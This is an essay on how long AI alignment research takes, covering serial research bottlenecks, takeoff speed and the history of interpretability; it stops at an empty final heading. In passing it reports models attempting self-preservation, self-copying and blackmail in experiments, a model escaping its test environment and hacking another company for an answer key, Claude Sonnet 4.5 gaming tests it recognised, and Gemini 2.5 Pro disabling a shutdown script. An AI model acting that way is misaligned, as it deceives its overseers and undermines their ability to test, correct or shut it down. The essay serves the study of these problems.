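# How long alignment research takes, and what is lost by waiting to commit to it

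## Alignment research, its deadlines and the choice to commit or wait

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. Some alignment work produces results within months, as when a team finds that a model flatters its users, changes the training data and tests again. Other work takes far longer because researchers must first find out what to measure, or invent the concepts needed to state the problem. A research agenda is a programme of connected research with one goal, and its lead time is the calendar time from serious commitment until people can rely on its results.

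Funders and researchers can commit to a slow research agenda now or wait until they know more about the dangers it addresses. Waiting has option value, because money held back can still go to the agenda that later evidence favours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for governments as the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting poses a further problem for research, because a legislature can pass a law within months of the evidence that prompted it, but ten years of research cannot be done that quickly.

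### Threat models and the evidence for them

A threat model is an account of how misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. In one threat model, a capable system ends up with goals its developers did not intend, recognises this, and behaves well until they can no longer correct it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described this kind of hidden failure to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). In another, which does not require concealment, systems learn to exploit loopholes in whatever their overseers measure, and the damage grows as people hand them more work. Which research helps depends on which threat model is right. Better behavioural tests may help a lot against loophole-seeking, but they help much less against a system that behaves well because it has noticed the test. A method that looks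 inside the model would be far more useful against such a system.

Scenario evidence consists of observations that show which threat model, or which pace of AI progress, is correct. There is still little of it. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only weak plausibility for scenarios in which AI escapes human control, and recommends continued monitoring of the abilities that would make them possible. Models have shown some of the behaviors these scenarios involve, under specific circumstances in controlled experiments. Casper and colleagues list attempted self-preservation, attempts by models to copy themselves out of their developers' systems, and blackmail. Kokotajlo points to an event outside the laboratory, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face,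 in search of an answer key. None of this settles whether more capable systems will conceal their aims, or how soon such systems will come.

### Timelines, deadlines and takeoff

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will transform the world, and writers define that point differently. Casper and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and "artificial superintelligence" for AI that can do any cognitive work far better than humans. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative when it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned.

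A research project's deadline is the date after which its result can no longer change how the arrival of very powerful AI goes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord treated transformative AI as the deadline for alignment. A research group's deadline is probably somewhat earlier, because developers need time to build a finding into the systems they are training. Nobody knows the date. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with a very wide range, while Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

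Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades, so people can study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. A fast takeoff takes months or only a few years. One way to estimate the speed is to forecast two milestones and look at the gap between them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, separately forecasts the full automation of coding and superintelligence.

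People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do the next round better and faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes this loop mathematically and finds that the most extreme case, growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, is harder to reach than recent economics-inspired models had suggested. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching that extreme, and much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes.

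Timelines can be long even if takeoff is fast. AI might stay below human level until 2045 and then pass far beyond it in a year. This is the most worrying combination for slow research, because researchers would have almost two decades to work but perhaps very little warning that anyone will need their results.

Casper and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI developers already use their internal models throughout their organisations, to develop new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight. AI agents have finished software tasks that would take people months to years, when the results were easy to check. The examples in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) include a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, can fill in forms, update customer records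 and troubleshoot software on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Models can often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the test results harder to trust.

### Three slow agendas

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, for example by finding which patterns of activity in a neural network correspond to which concepts. If it succeeded, developers could check a model for deception without relying on what the model says or does in a test. Some developers already supplement their alignment evaluations with such methods, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the newer techniques improve on simpler ones.

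Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and abstractions are. If it succeeds, engineers will be able to state what it means for a system to have a goal, and to predict whether the goal will survive as the system becomes more capable. It would not produce a deductive proof that a given AI is aligned. A defender of the work made this point in the discussion under *A note about differential technological development*, a post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, and expressed the more modest hope that theorems on abstract questions will help people understand how alignment works.

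Formal verification produces machine-checked proofs that a system meets a precise specification. Developers could use it to prove that AI-written code, or the software that confines an AI system, has particular safety properties. This would bring AI closer to the assurance that engineers expect of jet engines and nuclear reactors. According to Casper and colleagues, however, current methods cannot give strong assurances about how a leading AI model itself will behave.

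Each research agenda matures in three steps: a first clear result, then a method that works on leading AI systems, then a method that developers base decisions on. Lead time includes all three steps, so a celebrated first paper may come many years before the agenda can meet a deadline.

### The argument in four premises

The case against waiting joins a claim about how research proceeds to a claim about when evidence arrives.

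1. Some useful alignment agendas have long lead times, and money that arrives late cannot shorten them much.
2. Under a fast takeoff, scenario evidence arrives when less than that lead time remains before the deadline.
3. Early work on these agendas is well enough aimed to be worth its cost.
4. Nothing that becomes available later, such as AI labour, can replace the early work.

Therefore, funders and researchers who wait for the scenario evidence forfeit these agendas in the fast-takeoff scenarios.

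Long lead times, late evidence and the lack of a substitute are enough to show that the agendas will not be ready. Premise 3, that the agendas are well aimed, is needed to show that this is a loss, because it would not be one if the work were useless. The conclusion leaves open how likely a fast takeoff is, so someone who thinks it very unlikely can accept all four premises and still prefer to wait.

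**Lead times (premise 1).** Serial work consists of steps that must be done in order, so adding people does not shorten it proportionally. Parallel work can be divided among many people or machines at once. The premise is false if the slow agendas are slow mainly because few people work on them, since a large late budget would then make up for most of the lost years. A commenter under Soares's post argued that mathematics and theory are almost uniquely serial among human activities and that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the wartime speed-up of technology as evidence. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody has worked out how to do it even in principle.

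Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) counted serial depth, meaning a long succession of stages that each depend on the one before, among the reasons to start early. But he was least certain of this factor, since examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. The premise would also fail if no slow agenda turned out to be useful, perhaps because rough, practical alignment methods were good enough.

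**Late evidence (premise 2).** Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to resolve until the events are so close that only crude responses remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar view from the pace of change, which by default would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Refuting the premise would require early warning in a world still heading for a fast takeoff. For example, weak and harmless systems might show the decisive failure clearly enough to identify the right threat model fifteen years before strong systems arrive.

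Premise 2 would not apply in a slow takeoff, though this would not refute it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how a slow takeoff could happen. If AI research remains hard to divide among many machines, automating it may raise the technology's growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. The limits on parallel work that slow alignment research might then also delay the deadline.

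**Aim (premise 3).** Ord calls the difficulty nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to work on it. In his example, a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy would have been the better field, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do her work anyway. Writing in 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If a discount that steep still applies to the three agendas, premise 3 is doubtful. However, the expert surveys he used put human-level AI some 25 to 35 years away, and he made an exception for early research that helps people decide what to work on or draws academics into the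 field.

**Substitutes (premise 4).** The obvious substitute is AI systems that do the research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast, could do so in a few years, provided they are aligned and not deceiving anyone. Premise 4 is false if developers can get trustworthy AI researchers early enough to use them before the deadline. A commenter under Soares's post described a gradual version, "alignment escape velocity", in which people keep their methods just good enough for the current systems and use those systems to prepare for the next. Another substitute is for governments to postpone the deadline. Kokotajlo's group proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

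### Why this is not a forecast that AI will arrive soon

It is easy to hear the argument as a claim that powerful AI is close. The two claims are separate, and a very early arrival counts against committing to slow research. Let *L* be the lead time of an agenda, *D* the time from now until the deadline, and *E* the time from now until the scenario evidence arrives. An agenda that starts now is ready in time if *L* ≤ *D*. An agenda that starts when the evidence arrives is ready in time only if *E* + *L* ≤ *D*. Early commitment therefore changes the outcome only when

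*D* − *E* < *L* ≤ *D*,

which means that the lead time is longer than the warning but fits within the whole time available.

Suppose an agenda takes twelve years, the deadline is twenty years away, and the evidence comes two years before the deadline. People who start now finish eight years early, while people who wait for the evidence finish ten years late. If the evidence instead comes after five years, both groups finish in time, and the group that waited has a better idea of what to work on. If the deadline is only five years away, both groups fail, and the money would have done more good on faster work. A funder who is confident that transformative AI will arrive within five years therefore has less reason to back a twelve-year agenda than one who expects it in twenty.

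## What makes research slow: steps that cannot run in parallel

An agenda's lead time runs from serious commitment to the point when people can rely on the results. Serious commitment begins when a group with its own staff or money makes the agenda its main work, not when someone remarks in a paper that the question deserves study. People can rely on the results when a developer who acts on them has good reason to think they hold for the AI system at hand.

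Person-years measure labour, not lead time. Thirty person-years can mean three people working for ten years or ten people working for three, and the lead times differ by seven years. The time to adoption can be shorter or longer than the lead time. Companies sometimes use a method before anyone knows how far to trust it, as some AI developers have done with interpretability. A trustworthy method may go unused for years because too few people know how to apply it.

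The steps of maturity divide the lead time into stretches, each ending in an event with a date:

1. A first clear result. Researchers publish a finding that others can check, and the approach works on at least one case, however small.
2. A method that works on leading AI systems. Someone applies it to a model close to the best of its day and gets useful answers at a cost a developer could bear.
3. A method that developers base decisions on. A company releases, withholds or retrains a system because of what the method found.

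The decision in step 3 is an imperfect sign that a method is reliable, since a company can base a decision on a bad method. But unlike a gradual growth of trust, a decision tends to leave a record.

### The longest chain

Extra people shorten some of these stretches much more than others. Computer engineers express this limit as Amdahl's law: if a fraction *f* of a job runs *S* times faster, the whole job runs 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the law to scientific progress. Speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole only about 65% faster, and even an infinite speed-up of that 40% would make the whole at most 1.67 times as fast. He calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep their proportions. But if four years of a twelve-year agenda consist of steps that must follow one another at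 a fixed pace, the agenda will take at least four years, however large its budget.

Nate Soares used a similar idea in a toy model of alignment research, arguing against researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by saying that it advances alignment even more. In the model, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time. This work could take 180 people five years or, more realistically in his view, 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years from start to finish no matter how many people work on it.

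The four long pieces can run side by side, so what matters is the length of the longest chain and not the total amount of serial work. With *N* competent researchers, the time to finish is the larger of two numbers:

*T* = max(1000/*N*, 25).

Ten researchers would need a century, twenty would need fifty years and forty would need twenty-five. Four hundred would also need twenty-five.

Now suppose that AI arrives in 26 years, so a field of forty finishes with a year to spare. If someone's capabilities work brings AI forward by two years, to year 24, the long pieces will still be a year short. Soares calls this two-year loss "a death sentence". The field would miss the deadline even if the same work also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel research, because the field was not waiting for that part.

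The result is so stark because he put the deadline just beyond the end of the longest chain. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, since the research would still finish 13 years early. If AI were 20 years away, the research would come too late with or without the speed-up. Losing two years causes failure only if the original deadline is between 25 and 27 years away. If each of those two years has a 3% chance of containing the deadline, the speed-up lowers the chance of success by about six percentage points. That is a large loss for a side effect, but it is far from making failure certain.

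The example also assumes that the field has enough people. With only twenty competent researchers, the work would take fifty years, limited by the number of researchers. Free parallel research would then cut the time to twenty-five years, which could easily justify bringing the deadline two years closer. Soares's conclusion that serial labour is the bottleneck therefore depends on both how the problem divides and how many capable people are working on it.

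Faster AI progress also shortens the time left for research by an uncertain amount. In a separate forum debate, a commenter argued that making AI look a year more advanced today might shorten that time by only half a year, because adding computing power, raising investment and training new staff also take time. If the final years are worth twice as much to safety researchers, they would lose nothing overall. Those years are worth more for work that needs advanced systems to study, but for a chain of conceptual steps they are worth no more than any others.

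### Why new concepts might take decades

Soares expects long chains of sequential steps because he thinks alignment may need concepts nobody has yet. He thinks that observing how AI systems behave is easy to divide among researchers, since many people can watch many systems at once. The clearest case would be many researchers using good transparency tools to study the first artificial mind. Work that depends on having the right theory of minds or optimisation is hard to divide, and he places much current alignment research somewhere in between.

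His historical examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He doubts that results like these are possible unless one researcher withdraws for some years to rebuild the basic ideas. He also thinks that technical fields often develop around framings that are subtly wrong. A later generation then learns the field well enough to see the difficulty clearly and is young enough to look for a different approach. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. A field that had to go through it three times could hardly do so in five years, however large and well funded it became.

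Soares assumed the figure of 25 years without deriving it from the record of any field, and he considers it fast for the kind of iteration he has in mind. The examples do not settle the number either. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration to the finished equations. But he relied on geometry that Riemann had worked out in the 1850s, so a historian could defend a figure of eight years or of sixty. Famous breakthroughs are also a poor sample, because people remember them partly for being hard.

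### Christiano's more optimistic view

Paul Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI in 2019, was much less worried about the same trade-off. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, he said that speeding up all AI work in proportion, including safety, matters little for alignment and mostly makes everything happen sooner. He would also welcome a world with twice as many people in machine learning if half of them cared about the long term, though he accepted that this would leave less time to think about alignment.

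Christiano's answer makes sense only if additional people can make up for most of the lost years, though he did not discuss serial steps by name. Someone who believed the research requires a 25-year chain of serial steps could not accept his answer so easily.

His reasons are clearer in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded the same month. He expects many solvable algorithm problems to be solved within a year of effort, and many of the rest within ten or a hundred years. Plenty of technical problems seem intractable and are then solved after ten years of work. He added that messily stated problems are more likely to take a lot of effort, but he described that effort as "a bunch of stuff you have to do". That sounds like a large amount of work rather than deep work, and a large staff can get through it. His analogy to algorithm problems is weaker for a problem that nobody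 has managed to state, and alignment may be one.

Christiano's change of view shows that a researcher can reframe a problem well within a career, so a field need not always wait for a new generation. By 2019 he thought it mostly enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences, so that they stay informed and can correct its course. Six years earlier, he had thought that a safe AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. This is a single case, and nobody yet knows whether the newer framing is right.

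Christiano is closer to Soares on one point than his other views suggest. He sorted alignment work into conceptual research, experiments on human reasoning, and engineering with machine-learning systems. He was keen to put more people on the experiments but thought it somewhat hard to spend money on the conceptual research.

### Whether researchers add up

Soares also argues that alignment researchers with their own visions do not "stack". Two of them do not get through one programme twice as fast, because each follows a separate path. This would hold even if the work itself divided well. In his toy version, every vision eventually succeeds, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. A newcomer who starts in year 10 finishes in year 40, and the first success still comes in year 30.

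Christiano's estimate in the AI Impacts conversation depends on the opposite assumption, that researchers' contributions add up. He guessed that misalignment might cost 10% of the expected value of the future, that thorough preparation might reduce this to 5%, and that one more researcher could easily contribute a thousandth of the reduction.

Several commenters replied to Soares that pursuing separate approaches is less wasteful than it looks, because nobody knows which approach will be quick. If each new approach independently has a 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One commenter simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are far better than the rest, and found that the expected best result rose roughly in line with the number of draws. On this view, a young field should try many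 approaches first and concentrate later.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, studies the same choice in industry and concludes that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to succeed. Alignment seems to fit both conditions. He also finds that firms earn more by combining parallel attempts with attempts made one after another. Combining them is harder near a deadline, because a second attempt needs time after the first has failed.

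Betting on many approaches does not remove the minimum time, though, as the commenter who ran the simulation conceded. If even the luckiest approach needs ten years, then twenty approaches that begin five years before the deadline will all finish too late. Funding more approaches improves the chance of finding a short path only if the work starts early enough for such a path to be completed. The main question is therefore how long the shortest workable path is, and Soares stipulated both his 30-year and 25-year figures.

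### How long research takes in medicine

Medical researchers have at least tried to measure such delays. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that estimated the lag between health research and its use. Few were comparable, because they measured different things between different dates. Even the often-quoted average of 17 years comes from studies that covered different parts of the process.

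*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) traced seven interventions using more uniform dates, from "discovery", when someone had defined a treatment and selected it for testing, to the start of a national roll-out in the United Kingdom. Some of the dates are estimates.

| Intervention | Years from discovery to UK roll-out |
|---|---|
| Early intervention services for schizophrenia | 18 |
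| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug | 20 |
| Amlodipine, a heart and blood-pressure drug | 23 |
| Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms | 26 |
| Smoking reduction | 26, 39 or 54 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 49 |

Smoking has three figures because the length of the delay depends on the start and end dates chosen. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence that smoking causes illness, and a wide advertising ban came 54 years after it. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking. Figures for an alignment agenda will also differ if one writer counts from an early essay and another from the first funded team.

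Amlodipine entered large-scale trials six years after its discovery, and the national roll-out came another 17 years later. An estimate of the lead time based on the early successes would have missed most of it. Part of the delay was a historical accident, since the British body that issues treatment guidelines was founded only in 1999.

The numbers themselves do not carry over to AI. Doctors often have to wait years to see whether patients live longer, whereas an experiment on an AI model may take hours. Alignment research has no equivalent of a drug regulator with fixed trial phases, and a company can use a new method without first training thousands of therapists. The sample also leaves out research that never led to a treatment, so we cannot learn from it how long people spend on agendas that fail.

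The causes of delay apply better to alignment research. Hanney and colleagues separate the time that careful testing requires from delays that better policy could remove, and they suspect that some research was just waiting for money or approval. More funding shortens such waits. For example, when a shortage of therapists held back cognitive behavioural therapy, the health service paid to train more.

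Some steps that look serial can also overlap or be skipped. The first large randomised trial of aneurysm screening began in 1989, two years before the preceding study reported its results. HIV drugs had the shortest overall development times because American regulators let companies apply for approval without completing large-scale trials. Alignment researchers could skip steps too, but they would have less evidence that their methods worked. An unproven drug may be better than none for a dying patient, but a developer can choose not to release a powerful AI system, so a poorly tested method could make things worse by giving false confidence.

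### A ceiling on parallel research

Soares assumed a fixed amount of serial time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, instead asks what determines how many researchers a field can use at once, and how that number changes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he observes that a second factory with the same equipment doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

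He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". It includes tools for coordinating many AI agents on one project, and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a production line at once. If *R* stands for the labour, computing power and other raw inputs to research, and *P* for the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, then

effective research = min(*R*, *P*).

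Hiring more researchers speeds up progress while *R* is smaller than *P*, but once *R* exceeds *P*, further hiring has no effect until *P* rises. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell developed the model to study what happens after AI takes over AI research. Earlier analyses had mostly asked whether better AI researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past trends that they could. Trammell adds the growth of *P*, which gives three cases:

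- If *P* grows at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling never matters and the earlier analyses stand.
- If *P* grows faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, progress still explodes, but later and less steeply.
- If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster but does not explode.

The ceiling in AI research has two sources. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten each run. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI agents may be much better than people at this coordination, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their complete logs. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a sharp, one-time rise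 in the ceiling. He notes that each AI researcher may also become more capable, which speeds up work without adding researchers.

Others expect the feedback to outweigh the bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Growth became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not change the outcome as long as tasks were automated fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that, once automation is complete, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold, though it also names computing power for experiments as a possible limit. Trammell argues that a hundredfold workforce does not mean a hundredfold effective research effort. Faster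 automation raises *R*, which does not help where *P* is the smaller number.

Researchers have barely studied which number is smaller. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the increasing difficulty of finding later improvements. At some point additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and the experimenters could see whether better coordination tools move that point. His accompanying paper also suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT training work independently. If they do, people could have found them all at once. If they help mainly in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

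Trammell thinks that through most of history, a lack of research inputs has held technology back more than a lack of ways to divide the work. If alignment is typical in this respect, it is still below its ceiling and more people would speed it up. The model supports Soares's argument only if the conceptual part of alignment is an exception. NanoGPT would be a poor test of that, because a training run produces a score, unlike a new concept.

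The ceiling may delay the deadline too, so the outcome depends on which kind of research it slows more. Suppose that, at today's pace, superintelligence is 20 years of capabilities research away and an alignment agenda needs 12 more years. AI researchers then speed up both as far as the ceilings allow. If capabilities research runs five times as fast and the alignment agenda only one and a half times as fast, superintelligence comes after four years and the alignment results after eight. If the ceiling limits capabilities research to twice today's pace, superintelligence takes ten years, while the alignment results still take eight.

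## How long interpretability has taken

Soares stipulated his figure of 25 years, but interpretability research has a dated record. Most of it concerns mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The original aim was to break a network down completely and explain what every part does. Two of the leading teams have since turned to a smaller aim, building tools for answering specific questions about specific models. The two aims have very different lead times.

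### From image models to language models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the field's early period to 2014–2020, when Chris Olah and others studied image-recognition networks. They found single neurons that responded to a wheel or to a car, and worked out how some of these neurons connect. The car neuron, for example, takes input from the wheel neurons, so wheels in the right place, along with other visual cues, serve as evidence of a car. They published this circuit in 2020, and it counts as a first clear result.

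*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how Zeiler and Fergus looked inside networks in 2013 and used what they saw to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. But they wanted a better classifier and had no plan to explain a whole network, so 2014 is a fairer starting date than 2013.

Olah and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where the work moved to language models in 2021. The team soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but also found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The researchers attributed this to superposition, meaning that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from any given text. If basketball and tax law rarely come up together, they can share neurons without much confusion. Amodei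 writes that superposition blocked progress for a while, and the delay lasted about two years.

### How sparse autoencoders work

The way round it was the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model, perhaps a few thousand numbers. The autoencoder computes a much longer list *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

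*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

as small as possible, while holding the columns of *V* to a fixed length. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of *f* to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few items from a very large dictionary. Each item is a feature, and its column in *V* is the pattern of activity that goes with it.

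Nothing in this training refers to human concepts, so researchers find out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having an AI model read them. They can then test the label by turning the feature up or down. A larger λ gives a shorter description that is easier to read but rebuilds *x* less accurately.

In October 2023 Anthropic reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it had found a large number of readable features in a single-layer language model. The following year it found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented hedging or hesitating, and another the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3% or less.

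Sparse autoencoders came from signal processing, and several groups independently thought of this use for them. More researchers might therefore have ended the two-year block sooner, which suggests that conceptual steps don't always take a fixed time.

### Circuits in language models

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, tracks how some features influence others. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to activate "Austin". They also saw a model choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They had traced only a few circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions.

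Circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on large models. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes progress by researchers who instead explain small models as rigorously as they can. In 2022 the best-known circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left whole parts of the model unexplained. By late 2025 Gao's team at OpenAI could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They checked each circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and confirming that the behaviour remained. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because the team trained its models to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model.

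Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has since argued that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion mostly to ordinary, fixable problems in the first models studied. Some OpenAI staff saw this as a turning point, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz considers the work important but does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years working around an obstacle they had partly created. Soares expects this kind of delay when a framing is subtly wrong, although here the correction would have come from one of the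 original researchers rather than a new generation.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had set aside complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that ambitious work, their own and other people's, had made disappointing progress. They named several obstacles:

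- Concepts can be spread across layers as well as across neurons.
- When researchers disable one component to learn what it does, other components may take over its job, which spoils the experiment.
- A model that reasons at length, picks words partly at random and calls outside tools performs a far more complicated computation than one pass through a network.
- Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over, so the remainder is not just noise.

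The team did not rule out that full understanding would come with time and investment, but it wanted the field to treat that goal as one bet among several.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders weighed heavily in the decision. The team worked on them for much of 2024, hoping for a readable description of any activation. It showed that the method still worked on very large models, and it found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but the team could learn almost nothing from a slightly better one about what the features were useful for.

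The team learned more from a prediction that failed. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect, say, whether a request is harmful. The researchers expected a probe built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Other researchers found that such probes were better at spotting personal information, though ordinary probes did better on English text. Attempts to use sparse autoencoders to make models forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that across the field, the new maps of features generally failed to beat simpler methods, and gives lie detection as its example.

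Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. They revealed internal signals for whether a model knows any facts about a person or thing, and they helped researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model. The team concluded that they are a strong tool for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to look for is better off building a dataset for it. The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere.

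Nanda and colleagues now guide their research with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a research goal involving future models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the real goal. In one example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. The researchers give exploratory projects about two weeks to show promise, and they start every project with the simplest methods.

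Sometimes the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, is enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team found from its reasoning that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might get a perfect score even if it catches only models that write "I should lie now". In the hidden-goal exercise, the second group could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, which a real investigator might not have. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal.

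### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers then suppressed that recognition. They recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a "steering vector" that roughly represented the thought of being tested. Subtracting this vector while the model ran raised misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, though the DeepMind team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

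The 8% is uncertain because the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the bad actions instead of revealing them. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they list it as a possibility to check. They also consider current alignment tests highly contrived. Still, the 0% was clearly unreliable, and Anthropic learned that before the release.

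No one could have done this experiment in 2022. People had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. The technique owed little to the large investment in sparse autoencoders, but the earlier years of research had trained people to work with activations, and those people were available when the tests became unreliable. A funder who had waited for the evidence would have had to train them first.

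### Ngo's objection to the ten-year horizon

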